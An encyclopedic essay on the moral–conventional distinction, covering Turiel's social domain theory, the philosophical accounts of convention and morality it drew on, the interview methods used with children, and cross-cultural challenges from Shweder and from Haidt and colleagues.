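# The moral–conventional distinction as a test of grasping a moral concept

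## What separates a moral rule from a convention?

The moral–conventional distinction separates moral rules, such as the one against pushing a classmate off a swing, from conventions, such as the one against wearing pajamas to school. Nearly every child learns both kinds of rule. Breaking either will earn a scolding, and a child will readily call either act wrong. But if the teacher says everyone may wear pajamas tomorrow, wearing them is fine. Pushing a classmate off a swing would hurt the child just as badly even if the teacher allowed it, and most people would say it was still wrong.

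In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began to build a test on that difference. In this test, called the moral/conventional task, a person hears a short story about a transgression (an act that breaks a rule), judges whether the act is wrong, and then says whether it would still be wrong if the authority, the rule or the place were different. Turiel and his colleagues hold that children form moral and conventional concepts separately from early on, a view known as social domain theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers have since used their findings in disputes over whether morality is innate, what part emotion plays in moral judgment and whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Those disputes all depend on what "moral" and "conventional" mean, and Turiel took much of his definitions of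 the terms from philosophers.

### Two accounts of convention

The best-known philosophical account of convention is David Lewis's, from 1969, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls arguably still the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which several people must each choose what to do, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination would suit everybody. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they miss each other.

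Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in behavior that solves a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one already do. There must also be an incompatible alternative that people would have preferred everyone to follow if all but one already did. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary because they require such an alternative. Drivers in the United States, for example, keep to the right but could have kept to the left.

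In *Convention*, Lewis imagines party guests who care little how they dress but would each be embarrassed to be the odd one out. Each wears a tuxedo if the others will wear tuxedos, and a clown suit if the others will wear clown suits. The rule against wearing pajamas to school fits this pattern fairly well, but the rule against pushing a child off a swing does not fit it at all. The child doesn't want to be pushed off, whatever the other children are doing, and no practice of pushing would have served everyone equally well.

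Some cases are harder to place. The philosopher Wayne Davis objects that conventions of fashion solve no coordination problem, because people do not usually care how others dress. David Hume, whose analysis Lewis revived, traced property to convention, yet social domain theorists treat stealing as a clear moral transgression. They can both be right if convention settles whose bicycle it is but is not all that makes taking it wrong. A moral rule may therefore have nothing to apply to without a convention.

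Turiel refers to Lewis only occasionally. He relied more on John Searle, a colleague at Berkeley, whose *Speech Acts* appeared in the same year as Lewis's book. Searle's central contrast is between rules that regulate behavior people already engage in and rules that make a new form of behavior possible. People could drive before anyone decided which side of the road to use, but nobody could castle before there was chess. Searle calls rules of the second kind constitutive. They typically say that one thing counts as another in a certain context, as moving the king and rook in a certain way counts as castling in chess. In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle adds that such rules create "institutional facts", such as facts about money or professorships, whereas "brute facts" hold whether or not any institutions exist.

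Turiel thought that conventions help to define a social organization as well as coordinate the people in it. For example, calling a teacher by her first name is disrespectful only where a school has made titles a mark of respect. A bruise from a fall, by contrast, is a brute fact that doesn't depend on any such practice.

Dress codes are an awkward case for Searle's scheme, though. People wore clothes before any school told them which to wear, so a ban on pajamas looks like a rule that regulates an existing activity. Brinck (2015), in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*, makes a related objection to a set of experiments that model children's social norms on Searle's constitutive rules, arguing that the two concepts are distinct. In practice, Turiel used a looser notion of convention than Lewis's or Searle's. Conventions are local, people or their leaders can decide to change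 them, and they help a group coordinate. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, a more recent study of preschoolers' judgments about humans and robots, restates the theory and includes signaling group membership among the functions of conventions, which partly answers Davis's point about fashion.

### Moral as opposed to what?

The word "moral" has two opposites, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. People who ask whether a judgment is moral often want to know whether it is correct or justified, in which case the opposite is *immoral*. They may instead want to know whether it is a moral judgment at all, rather than a legal, religious, aesthetic or prudential one, in which case the opposite is *non-moral*. The terminology comes from the philosopher William Frankena. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) explains that the large philosophical literature Turiel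 drew on was about the contrast with the non-moral.

Stich asks whether the unwritten rules about waiting in line for a bus, or rules on how to dress for a funeral, are moral rules or only etiquette. In 1957 John Ladd published a detailed study of the Navajo that described a largely egoistic set of rules for conduct, and philosophers wanted to know whether such rules were a morality. If they were not, perhaps the Navajo had no moral code, and having one is not a human universal. These questions are about whether rules count as moral, not whether they are good. Frankena proposed that a morality must consider the effects of actions on other people from those people's own point of view. Pure egoism does not meet this requirement, but "Nazi ethics" does, because it requires a person to consider fellow Germans.

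The moral/conventional task distinguishes only moral judgments from non-moral ones. Someone who holds that blasphemy is wrong in every country, whatever any government permits, treats it as a moral matter by the standard of the test, but no pattern of answers could settle whether blasphemy really is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the distinction, Turiel's followers and some of their critics sometimes offer evidence that a judgment is moral and not conventional, then write as though they had established that the judgment is true.

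### What Turiel took from Hare and Gewirth

Turiel needed a way to tell whether a child was making a moral judgment, so he turned two philosophical proposals into questions a child could answer.

R. M. Hare, whose book *The Language of Morals* (1952) set off much of the debate, proposed that moral rules must be universalizable. He meant that their wording may contain only general predicates, not names or definite descriptions (phrases such as "the tallest boy in the class"). This excludes a rule for the pupils of one named school. The predicates can be as narrow as one likes. Stich notes that a rule for people with four left-handed grandparents would qualify, because it covers all such people, wherever and whenever they live.

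Turiel applied the idea to people's judgments rather than to the wording of rules. If a girl makes the moral judgment that it is wrong to push someone off a swing at her school, she should also think it wrong in another town or country, and in the past or the future, as long as the circumstances are similar. Later researchers call this generalizability.

The change matters because Hare's condition alone would not keep pajamas out of morality. One can write the local custom into the rule, and "nobody should wear pajamas to a school that forbids them" contains no names and applies to everyone everywhere. This rule differs from a moral one only when the other school has no such prohibition. Separating the two therefore depends on whether the absence of a prohibition makes the circumstances relevantly different, and Hare's requirement about wording does not settle that.

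Turiel quotes a 1978 passage in which Alan Gewirth describes moral obligations as categorical, meaning that people "cannot rightly evade" them by appealing to their own desires, or to variable opinions, ideals or institutional practices. Turiel used the part about institutions. If institutional practices cannot cancel a moral obligation, then pushing someone off a swing should remain wrong in a school with no rule against it, even if the principal says that there is no rule. This second judgment, that an act stays wrong even when someone in charge permits it, is called authority independence.

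The part about desires would have been much less useful for telling the two kinds of rule apart, because conventions also seem to bind people who would rather ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives the example of a thank-you note, which many philosophers want to say a guest really ought to send, whatever the guest wants. Yet a guest who doesn't send one need not have acted immorally, and what sort of "ought" this is remains an open problem. So a child who says "you have to, even if you don't feel like it" might be talking about either kind of rule.

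Hare and Gewirth took part in a long and inconclusive debate. Hare also held that moral rules entail commands. Other philosophers proposed that moral rules must override all other considerations, that neighbors punish people who break them with reproach or ostracism, or that people who break them feel guilt. Each proposal met with objections. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that many moral judgments are not universalizable, and followers of Wittgenstein denied that the word "moral" has any necessary conditions. Philosophers also disagreed about the task. Hare wanted to describe the concept that people already use, while Frankena thought it legitimate to propose a better one. The debate had faded by the 1990s, and Stich suspects this was mostly because philosophers had explored the main options and had few new arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002)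 says there is little reason to expect a single definition to serve all moral discussions, since "morality" sometimes means a code that a group accepts and sometimes a code that all rational people would put forward under suitable conditions.

Philosophers disagreed about what makes a rule moral, so Turiel had no settled definition to use. He adopted some of their proposals but not, for example, the idea that moral rules are always more important than other rules. Unlike some philosophers, he also held that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights. Stephen Toulmin had argued in 1950 that concern for social harmony is part of the meaning of "moral", whereas Turiel treated an appeal to keeping social life running smoothly as a sign that a person is thinking about a convention. Whether his criteria identify moral judgments, or only judgments with the features he chose, became a main point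 of dispute.

### The view Turiel opposed

Turiel was arguing most immediately against two psychologists, his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg and Jean Piaget, whose work Kohlberg built on. Both thought that moral thinking develops in stages. In the earliest stage a child's morality is "heteronomous", which means that it consists of rules that other people impose and enforce. On Kohlberg's account, children between about two and a half and six judge an act wrong because they know it is likely to be punished, and their idea of wrongness includes little else. They see only later that some rules rest on something other than adults' say-so. Turiel called this a differentiation model, because in it morality starts out mixed with convention and gradually separates from it.

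All three men thought that children work out their moral ideas largely by reasoning about their own experience, and none thought that morality is simply inborn or handed down by parents. Turiel disagreed with the other two about the starting point. He believed that children distinguish between morality and convention from early on, so there is no stage at which they treat all rules as the same kind.

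### Knowing the verdicts and grasping the concept

It is hard to decide between these views by asking children what is wrong, because Kohlberg's young child and Turiel's would both say that pushing is wrong and that wearing pajamas to school is wrong. So would a child who had memorized a list of forbidden acts without knowing why any of them was on it. The three might differ in their understanding of what these judgments depend on, but the difference would show only when the circumstances change.

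Suppose the teacher permits both acts. A child for whom "wrong" means "likely to be punished" should conclude that both are now all right, since neither will be punished. A child who merely repeats the list may well say that both are still wrong, since both are still on it. A child with some grasp of the difference between a moral rule and a convention should say that wearing pajamas is now all right but pushing is still wrong.

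A child's answer about a moral rule is weak evidence without their answer about a convention, and vice versa. A child who had only memorized a list of forbidden acts would also say "It would still be wrong to push him." Stronger evidence is a child's readiness to give up one prohibition while keeping another that had seemed just as firm. This contrast is a reason to think the questions test a concept, because having the concept of a moral wrong partly means knowing which changes in the world would make an act stop being wrong, and a list of forbidden acts does not contain that information.

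The inference can fail in both directions. Tyler Burge, criticizing Lewis, imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, though they do not know it. A child who has heard of only one way to dress for school might likewise say that wearing pajamas to school is wrong everywhere, only because they do not know how children dress at other schools. In the other direction, adults tell children that hitting is never allowed, no matter who says it is, and a child can memorize that sentence without grasping the moral concept.

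## How does the test work, and what do children say?

The moral/conventional task is an interview, and small differences in its wording matter more than one might expect. *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012) gives the exact words used with 70 preschoolers in the northeastern United States.

### The questions

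The children were between about two and a half and four years old at the first interview. The interviewer showed them colored drawings of events at daycare. Four stories were about moral transgressions (hitting, shoving, teasing and calling another child names) and four were about conventional ones. The child who broke the rule was the same sex as the child being interviewed.

The interviewer began by asking whether it was OK or not OK for the child in the picture to do what it showed, such as pushing someone off a swing. The later questions only make sense if the answer is "not OK", because their purpose is to classify a judgment that the act is wrong.

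Smetana and colleagues asked children whether the act would be OK if the teacher didn't see it, and later whether it would be OK if all the teachers got together and said that kids could do it. They scored the first answer as authority independence and the second as a judgment about whether the rule can be altered. In most of the literature, though, authority independence concerns whether an authority's permission would make the act OK, as in their second question.

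The two questions expose different misunderstandings. A girl who thinks "wrong" means "likely to be punished" should say that pushing is fine when the teacher isn't looking. A boy who thinks "wrong" means "against what the teachers want" should say that pushing is still wrong then, because the teachers still don't want it. He should say it is fine only if all the teachers permit it.

The next question tests rule contingency, which is whether the child thinks the act is wrong only while a rule forbids it. Smetana and colleagues asked, "What if no one ever told him it was wrong?" But a child might say pushing would then be OK because a boy who has never heard of the rule isn't to blame, which is an opinion about excuses. Asking about a school that has no rule against pushing avoids this problem.

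The interviewer then asked about the same act in another place, either the child's home or another school. For pajamas, another school is a better test, because every preschooler knows that people wear pajamas at home and can answer correctly without understanding conventions. Older children can answer questions about other countries. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011), an overview from the standpoint of social domain theory, separates two such questions: whether it would be all right for another society not to have the rule, and whether it would be all right for someone in that society to do the act if there is no rule.

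Many researchers also ask how bad the act is, often on a five-point scale, or whether the child should get in trouble "a little bit or a lot". But Killen and Smetana (2015) point out that judgments of severity and deserved punishment need not be moral, since there are also better and worse ways to brush one's teeth or do algebra. An adult can be much more annoyed by a serious breach of etiquette than by a small unkindness.

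Finally, most versions of the interview include a request for a reason, or justification. Gasser, Dammert and Murphy (2022), in *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, give "because it hurts" and "it is unfair!" as typical reasons for moral judgments, and "because there is a rule against it" and "it would get very chaotic" for conventional ones. For the swing and the pajamas, typical answers look like this:

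| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do this? | No | No |
| What if all the teachers said children could? | Still wrong | OK then |
| What if the school had no rule against it? | Still wrong | OK then |
| What about a school in another town? | Wrong there too | OK if they allow it |
| Why is it wrong? | "Because it hurts" | "Because there is a rule against it" |
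| Classification | Moral | Conventional |

### From answers to a classification

The answers about authority, rules and places are called criterion judgments, and they mostly determine how a judgment is classified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers usually classify a judgment as moral if the participant thinks the act is wrong, would be wrong even if an authority permitted it, and is wrong elsewhere too. They classify it as conventional if the participant thinks the act is wrong but that an authority could permit it and that it need not be wrong elsewhere.

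Researchers code children's justifications separately from their criterion judgments. Appeals to harm, justice or rights count as moral. Appeals to custom, tradition, coordination or what someone in charge has said count as conventional, and so does "you'll get punished". A child could therefore give moral criterion judgments about pushing but a conventional reason for them.

The test has two yes-or-no criteria, so four combinations of answers are possible, but the scoring has categories for only two. A participant might think that nobody has the authority to permit an act but that it is fine for people elsewhere to do it, or that someone can permit it but that it is wrong elsewhere. These mixed answers are rare for swings and pajamas but do occur for religious rules, discussed below.

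The claim that children "distinguish" the two kinds of transgression is also somewhat loose. It often means that a group of children gave the moral answer more often for one set of stories than for the other, which can be true even if few of them gave the complete pattern in the table for every story.

### Asking children about what they had just seen

In one of the earliest studies, children judged real events instead of stories. Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, observed misbehavior in ten preschools. Their 1976 conference paper on the first results describes the procedure. The schools were around Santa Cruz, California, and the children were three to five years old. Two researchers visited each school for two 90-minute sessions. When a child broke a rule, one researcher recorded a description of the event and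 the other interviewed a child who had seen it.

The researchers classified each child's judgment by rule contingency. They counted it as moral if the child said the act was wrong whether or not there was a rule against it, and as conventional if the child said it was wrong only if there was a rule. Someone who did not know the hypothesis then read descriptions of the events and sorted them independently. This person classified an event as moral if it resulted in an injustice, such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise, and as conventional if it disturbed the social order, as when a child made a mess or jumped rope indoors.

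In the final data, the children's judgments agreed with the researchers' classification in 83 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent (43 out of 46) in the first results. The children did much better than chance, which would give agreement about half the time because the first four schools produced 48 moral events and 50 conventional ones.

This evidence is unusually good in that the result does not depend on how well the researchers chose stories, since nobody wrote these events to be textbook cases. But the classification used a single criterion, so it does not show what the same children would have said about authority or other places.

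Nucci and Turiel also recorded how people reacted. Adults initiated almost all the responses to conventional transgressions, while children and adults responded equally often to moral ones. In the 1976 figures, adults reacted about as strongly to both kinds, averaging 1.42 for moral transgressions and 1.45 for conventional ones on the researchers' scale of intensity. One teacher, furious that a boy had drawn on something with a crayon, told him that he would be scrubbing it off after school. The similar averages are evidence against the idea that children simply learn which acts make adults angriest and call those the moral ones.

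Most later researchers used pictures and short stories. Smetana's 1981 study of preschoolers was among the first to do so, and she and her colleagues were still drawing on its stories three decades later. According to *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction*, the study is also part of the evidence that by age four children distinguish fairly consistently between familiar moral and conventional transgressions at home and at preschool.

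### Which answers come first

Children start giving the different moral answers at different ages. The youngest children known to have drawn the distinction consistently were two and a half, in a 1990 study by Smetana and Braeges. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* reports that these toddlers were more likely to say that hitting was wrong both at home and at another daycare than to say the same of failing to put toys away. They did not distinguish the two on the other criteria. By about three and a half, children in the study also treated moral transgressions as more serious and less dependent on a rule.

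Generalizability was the first criterion on which children separated moral from conventional rules, but this doesn't show that two-year-olds think of moral rules as universal. A toddler may have noticed that hitting gets a child into trouble both at home and at daycare, while leaving toys on the floor does so in only one of them. Remembering this would be enough to produce the toddlers' answers.

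In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues interviewed 70 children three times over a year. These were apparently the same 70 children as in the study of theory of mind. At the start, when they were between two and a half and four, the children distinguished moral from conventional transgressions on every criterion except deserved punishment, on which only the older children distinguished them. Their understanding that moral transgressions are wrong independently of authority grew over the year.

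Children did not improve as consistently on other criteria. In Smetana and colleagues' analysis, children with a more advanced theory of mind, the understanding of what other people want, believe and intend, later judged moral rules to be *more* alterable and moral transgressions to deserve less punishment. Greater theory of mind at first led children to treat moral transgressions as less independent of rules, and only later as more independent.

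As these children came to understand other minds better, their answers moved away from the moral pattern. If every step toward that pattern is progress, their grasp of morality was getting worse, but the wording of the rule question offers another explanation. A child who has begun to understand ignorance has a new reason to be lenient toward someone whom "no one ever told". Such an answer is scored as conventional, even though it may rest on good moral reasoning.

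Killen and Smetana note that very young children may recognize that someone in authority can make an act legitimate without yet understanding that people can change the conventional rule itself. After age four, children extend the moral–conventional distinction to acts outside their own experience and get better at abstract questions, such as whether an act would be wrong in another culture.

Young children also respond to more than injury. Killen and Smetana describe a 1993 study by Marie Tisak in which children thought it worse for a child to push another off a swing than for a child to jump off on purpose, even when the consequences were similar. If "wrong" had meant only "somebody gets hurt" to them, they should have judged the two acts about equally wrong.

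### Rules that only God could change

Children know that schools can change their dress codes. Religious rules are a harder test, because believers may think that no human has the authority to change them. In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven nonmoral religious ones. They asked whether religious authorities could alter the rule, whether the act would be wrong for people outside the religion, and whether it would be wrong if God had said nothing about it. They repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children.

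The participants said that religious authorities could not change the moral rules, and they said the same about some of the nonmoral ones. But they applied only the moral rules to people outside their religion, and they thought moral transgressions would be wrong even if God had said nothing about them. They justified the moral rules by appealing to justice and human welfare.

Some religious rules therefore combined one mark of a moral rule with one mark of a convention. For example, an Orthodox Jewish child might hold that no rabbi could lift the ban on working on the Sabbath, yet see nothing wrong with a Christian neighbor mowing the lawn on Saturday. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997) reports a similar contrast among 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents, most of whom saw typical moral rules in their religion as generalizable and independent of God's word,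 and typical nonmoral rules as contingent.

This complicates the use of authority independence as a sign of moral judgment. A child who says that no teacher or rabbi could permit something may still think it is wrong only because another authority, God, forbids it. The interviewer has to ask about whichever authority the child believes made the rule. Questions about teachers are enough for the pajama rule because teachers, or people like them, made it.

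A child who says that hitting would be wrong if God said nothing about it may not say that it would be wrong if God commanded it. Nucci and Turiel asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children about God's commands. Reinecke and Solomon, in *Children deny that God could change morality*, later asked 129 children in the United States whether God could change moral and physical truths, such as "it's not okay to call someone a mean name" and the claim that fire is hotter than snow. They found an emerging tendency to say that God's power to change morality is limited. However, the four- to six-year-olds did not yet distinguish between the different kinds of proposition, though children of that age generally do well on questions about teachers. A child may therefore be able to say that a teacher cannot make hitting right without believing that nothing could.

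### Children who protest

Interviews depend on what children can put into words, and a three-year-old may be repeating what adults have said. Other researchers therefore have a puppet or a person break a rule in front of a child and watch what the child does. According to the summary in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2018), children from around age three spontaneously object both when someone breaks a simple game rule and when someone harms another or violates their rights. In one experiment that Killen and Smetana describe, three-year-olds watched a puppet destroy a picture that another puppet had made. The children protested and told on the culprit, although the picture wasn't theirs.

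Children protest when someone breaks either a moral or a conventional rule, but whom they protest against depends on the kind of rule. In 2012, Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello found that three-year-olds objected to harmful acts equally whether the offender belonged to their own group or to another. When the offender broke the conventional rules of a game, the children objected mainly if the offender belonged to their own group.

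This result is a behavioral counterpart to generalizability. The children acted as though the rule against harm applied to everybody, while the rules of the game applied only to people who could be expected to follow them. The result also answers the worry about parroting fairly well, since parents seldom tell a child to excuse foreigners from the rules of a game. It does not test authority independence, because nobody in charge had given the puppets permission.

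Children's readiness to object to harm also seems to become stable earlier than their readiness to object to a broken convention. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances from 2.5 to 3.5* reports that children's moral protest was stable over that year, while their conventional protest was not.

### What the answers ruled out

These findings are hard to reconcile with the early stage of imposed rules that Piaget and Kohlberg described, which Piaget thought lasted until children were about eight to ten. Preschoolers say that hitting is wrong even when no teacher is there to punish it, and even when the teachers have agreed to allow it. Gasser and colleagues count more than 100 studies that support an early capacity for moral judgment. Dahl and Srinivasan's recent review in *Moral Development* (2026) still describes children's judgments much as Turiel did, reporting that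 three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong where there was no rule against it, even if adults had given permission.

Turiel's stronger claim, that there is no stage at which children treat all rules alike, is less well supported. The two-and-a-half-year-olds in Smetana and Braeges' study distinguished moral from conventional rules on only one of several criteria, and they may have done so by remembering what happens at home. They may have had the concepts but found the questions too hard, or they may have been only beginning to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Interviews cannot show which is true, because much younger children cannot answer the questions. The evidence does show that if there is such a stage, it ends several years earlier than Piaget or Kohlberg thought.

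The narrow range of stories also limits the test. Kelly and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction*, object that almost all the evidence comes from harmful acts that primary school children might commit in the schoolyard. Turiel had good reason to use such stories, since young children can't be expected to judge unfamiliar acts such as tax fraud. But preschoolers have heard more lectures about hitting and name-calling than about almost anything else, so memorized answers would be hardest to notice in these stories.

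Smetana and colleagues also kept the pictures simple by deliberately giving no information about what the offender wanted, believed or intended. When researchers add such information, young children often struggle. Killen and colleagues found in 2011 that children who failed standard tests of false belief were harsher on a child who had accidentally thrown away something another child wanted, and took the accident to be intentional. So a four-year-old can be firm that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says and still misjudge an ordinary accident.

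One way to avoid memorized answers is to use an act that no adult has ever warned a child about. Fedra and Schmidt did this with 24 preschoolers with an average age of five. A toy elephant looked at an object, such as a spoon, and called it something else, such as a cat. In one condition, the children knew that if the elephant said anything wrong, the experimenter would take away a toy owl's gems and make the owl sad. In the other, the experimenter would only put a ball of paper in a box.

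Nobody teaches children that it is bad to call a spoon a cat, so they had to work out for themselves when this otherwise harmless remark would hurt someone. On a scale from 1 ("very good") to 4 ("very bad"), the five-year-olds rated the false statement 3.29 on average when it would make the owl lose her gems, and 2.54 when it would not. But only 8 of the 24 children rated the elephant's harmful statement as worse than the harmless one, though they would presumably have had no trouble with a story about hitting. Only 7 mentioned the consequences when they explained their judgment of the harmful statement.

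## Do people everywhere confine morality to harm, justice and rights?

Turiel thought that hitting, shoving and name-calling were moral matters, unlike wearing pajamas to school, because they hurt somebody. In 1983 he defined the moral domain as "prescriptive judgments of justice, rights and welfare" about how people ought to treat one another, and by welfare he mainly meant freedom from harm.

Turiel meant this as a finding, not a decision about how to use a word. In 1981 he wrote, with the anthropologist Richard Shweder and Nancy Much, that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated". He also wasn't reporting how English speakers use the term, because he thought they used it inconsistently. Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, gives a more plausible reading, developed with Edouard Machery, on which Turiel first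 built a test that picked out many obviously moral judgments and then tried to describe all the judgments it would pick out. He and his colleagues changed the description as results came in. In 1977 it mentioned only justice, while recent versions include fairness and equality.

On this reading, the definition leads to two predictions. If people think an act is harmful, unjust or a violation of someone's rights, they should give the moral pattern of answers, saying that it stays wrong elsewhere and even with permission. They should not give that pattern for acts they think are none of these things. Studies of children support the first prediction for familiar acts. The second had less support, because most of the harmless acts in those studies were breaches of dress codes and classroom rules, and people forbid many other acts with no obvious victim.

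### The widow who ate fish

Shweder was the first influential critic of the second prediction. In a 1987 study, he, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed orthodox Hindus in the neighborhood around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. Their 39 cases covered food, clothing, forms of address, sleeping arrangements and funeral rites, as well as plain cruelty.

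According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both the Americans and the Indians treated kicking a dog sleeping on the road as a moral transgression. They disagreed about an eldest son who has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians thought both were serious transgressions. Their answers to Shweder's follow-up questions suggested that they considered these transgressions moral. The Indians answered the same way about so many other cases that Shweder and his colleagues found almost no conventions in Bhubaneswar.

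Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied the same year that the two groups were not really judging the same acts. Shweder himself had reported in an earlier paper that people in Bhubaneswar believed that if a son ate chicken the day after his father died, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also thought of fish as a "hot" food that arouses desire, so a widow who ate it might be tempted to sleep with someone. That would offend her dead husband's spirit and bring great suffering. Anyone who believed this would have reason to think that the widow could hurt somebody by eating fish. The Indians and the Americans might therefore agree that harming people is wrong and disagree only about what harms them.

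This is a good reply to the two cases, but it is too easy to make. Shweder did not ask about harm, so nobody knew whether the participants were thinking of the father's soul when they answered. Where people believe in watchful spirits, a researcher can find a victim for almost any broken rule. Believers can too, and they may mention a suffering soul to explain a prohibition they would have accepted anyway. If researchers can supply the harm themselves, no case could count against Turiel's prediction.

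### Harmless stories in three cities

The obvious remedy was to ask people whether anyone was hurt. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city they interviewed 60 richer people and 60 poorer ones, half of each group adults and half children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were all university students. The poorer adults were people the researchers approached outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia; maids, gardeners and other manual workers in Porto Alegre; and night-school students in Recife.

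Haidt and colleagues wrote five stories about acts that they expected people to find offensive but harmless:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is very busy.
- A family's dog dies when a car hits it, and they cook it and eat it for dinner.
- A brother and sister find a secret hiding place and kiss each other passionately on the mouth.
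- A man buys a dead chicken once a week, has sex with it, then cooks it and eats it.

Only adults heard the story about the chicken. The Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let public school children hear the one about the siblings, so the poorer children there heard about a boy who makes himself throw up so he can eat more candy. For comparison, everyone also heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who goes to school without his uniform and a man who eats with his hands.

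After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. Haidt and colleagues used two further questions to identify moral judgments. One was whether the person in the story should be "stopped or punished in any way". For the other, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad.

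Adults named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13 percent of cases. They more often thought that people might harm themselves, for instance by getting sick from the chicken. The siblings were the exception, since most adults saw possible harm in what they did, to the siblings themselves or to others, such as parents who might find out. But adults' perceptions of harm did not differ significantly by city or class, so the reply that Turiel and his colleagues gave to Shweder does not work here.

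The table shows the percentage of adults who said one of the two countries had a bad custom. The last column excludes answers from anyone who saw any victim in that story or who would not have been bothered by the act.

| Adults | Pushing a child off a swing | No school uniform | Five offensive stories | The same, if harmless but bothersome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83 | 40 | 70 | 76 |
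| Recife, students | 50 | 14 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87 | 20 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87 | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, students | 67 | 7 | 14 | 10 |

If people moralized only what they saw as harmful, the figures in the last column should be close to zero, but only the Philadelphia students' figures are. Class mattered much more than city, which surprised the researchers. The students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like poorer people living around their own campus. In Philadelphia, 57 percent of the poorer adults thought a custom of eating one's dead dog was bad, compared with 7 percent of the students. For the chicken, the figures were 87 and 23 percent.

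Race cannot explain the gap between richer and poorer participants in Porto Alegre, where everyone in the sample was White. That gap was nearly as large as the one in Philadelphia, which race could have produced because all the richer participants there were White and all the poorer ones were Black.

Children were harsher than adults, though they were no more likely to see a victim. The poorer children in Recife also condemned conventional acts. All of them said that a custom of pushing children off swings was bad, but 87 percent also called it bad to go to school without a uniform, and 80 percent to eat with one's hands. In a warm-up, the interviewer had explained that it is fine for countries to have different customs and had checked that each child agreed.

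Besides challenging Turiel's definition, these answers suggest that some 10-year-olds hardly distinguish between moral and conventional rules. The wording of the question about countries may partly explain the answers. It doesn't make clear whether schools in the first country require uniforms, so a child might have imagined that pupils there were breaking a rule. But when poorer children in Philadelphia answered the same question, only 17 percent condemned the country without uniforms.

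Haidt and colleagues also checked how well perceived harm predicted people's answers about the two countries. In the groups that mostly moralized the offensive stories, participants' views on whether there was a victim matched their answers in 56 percent of cases, while their reports of whether the act would have bothered them matched in 70 percent. This hints that emotion matters, which later experiments on disgust examined more directly. Among the students and the richer Philadelphia children, harm was the better predictor.

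### Did Haidt ask the right questions?

Social domain theorists do not accept a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgment, since people can be punished for breaking any kind of rule. Haidt's own results support them. In Philadelphia, 83 percent of the poorer adults said the boy without a uniform should be stopped or punished, but only 10 percent thought a country where people did this had a bad custom. Among the students, the figures were 62 and 7 percent. Most people evidently regarded the uniform rule as a local convention that the school should enforce.

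Stich counts eight questions in Shweder's questionnaire, including three that Turiel and his colleagues do not use to classify a judgment as moral: how serious the offense was, whether it was a sin and whether it would still be wrong in secret. In their 1987 reply to Shweder, Turiel and his colleagues reported that people judged some conventional transgressions, such as wearing pajamas to school, to be more serious than some moral ones, such as stealing a pencil. They also noted that even the Americans in Shweder's study gave few conventional answers, although Americans in other studies gave many. Perhaps Shweder's questions made conventions look like moral rules in both India and the United States.

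The class difference Haidt found does not depend on the question about punishment, because it is just as clear in the answers about the two countries. The question about countries comes close to asking about generalizability, but some educated people may simply dislike criticizing foreign countries. Half of the students in Recife would not say that a country where people often push children off swings has a bad custom, although 80 percent of them wanted the girl in the story stopped or punished. To check for this, Haidt and colleagues measured how sharply each person separated the swing story from the offensive ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, students in Philadelphia averaged 51 and poorer adults there averaged 24. General tolerance of foreign customs would not produce that difference.

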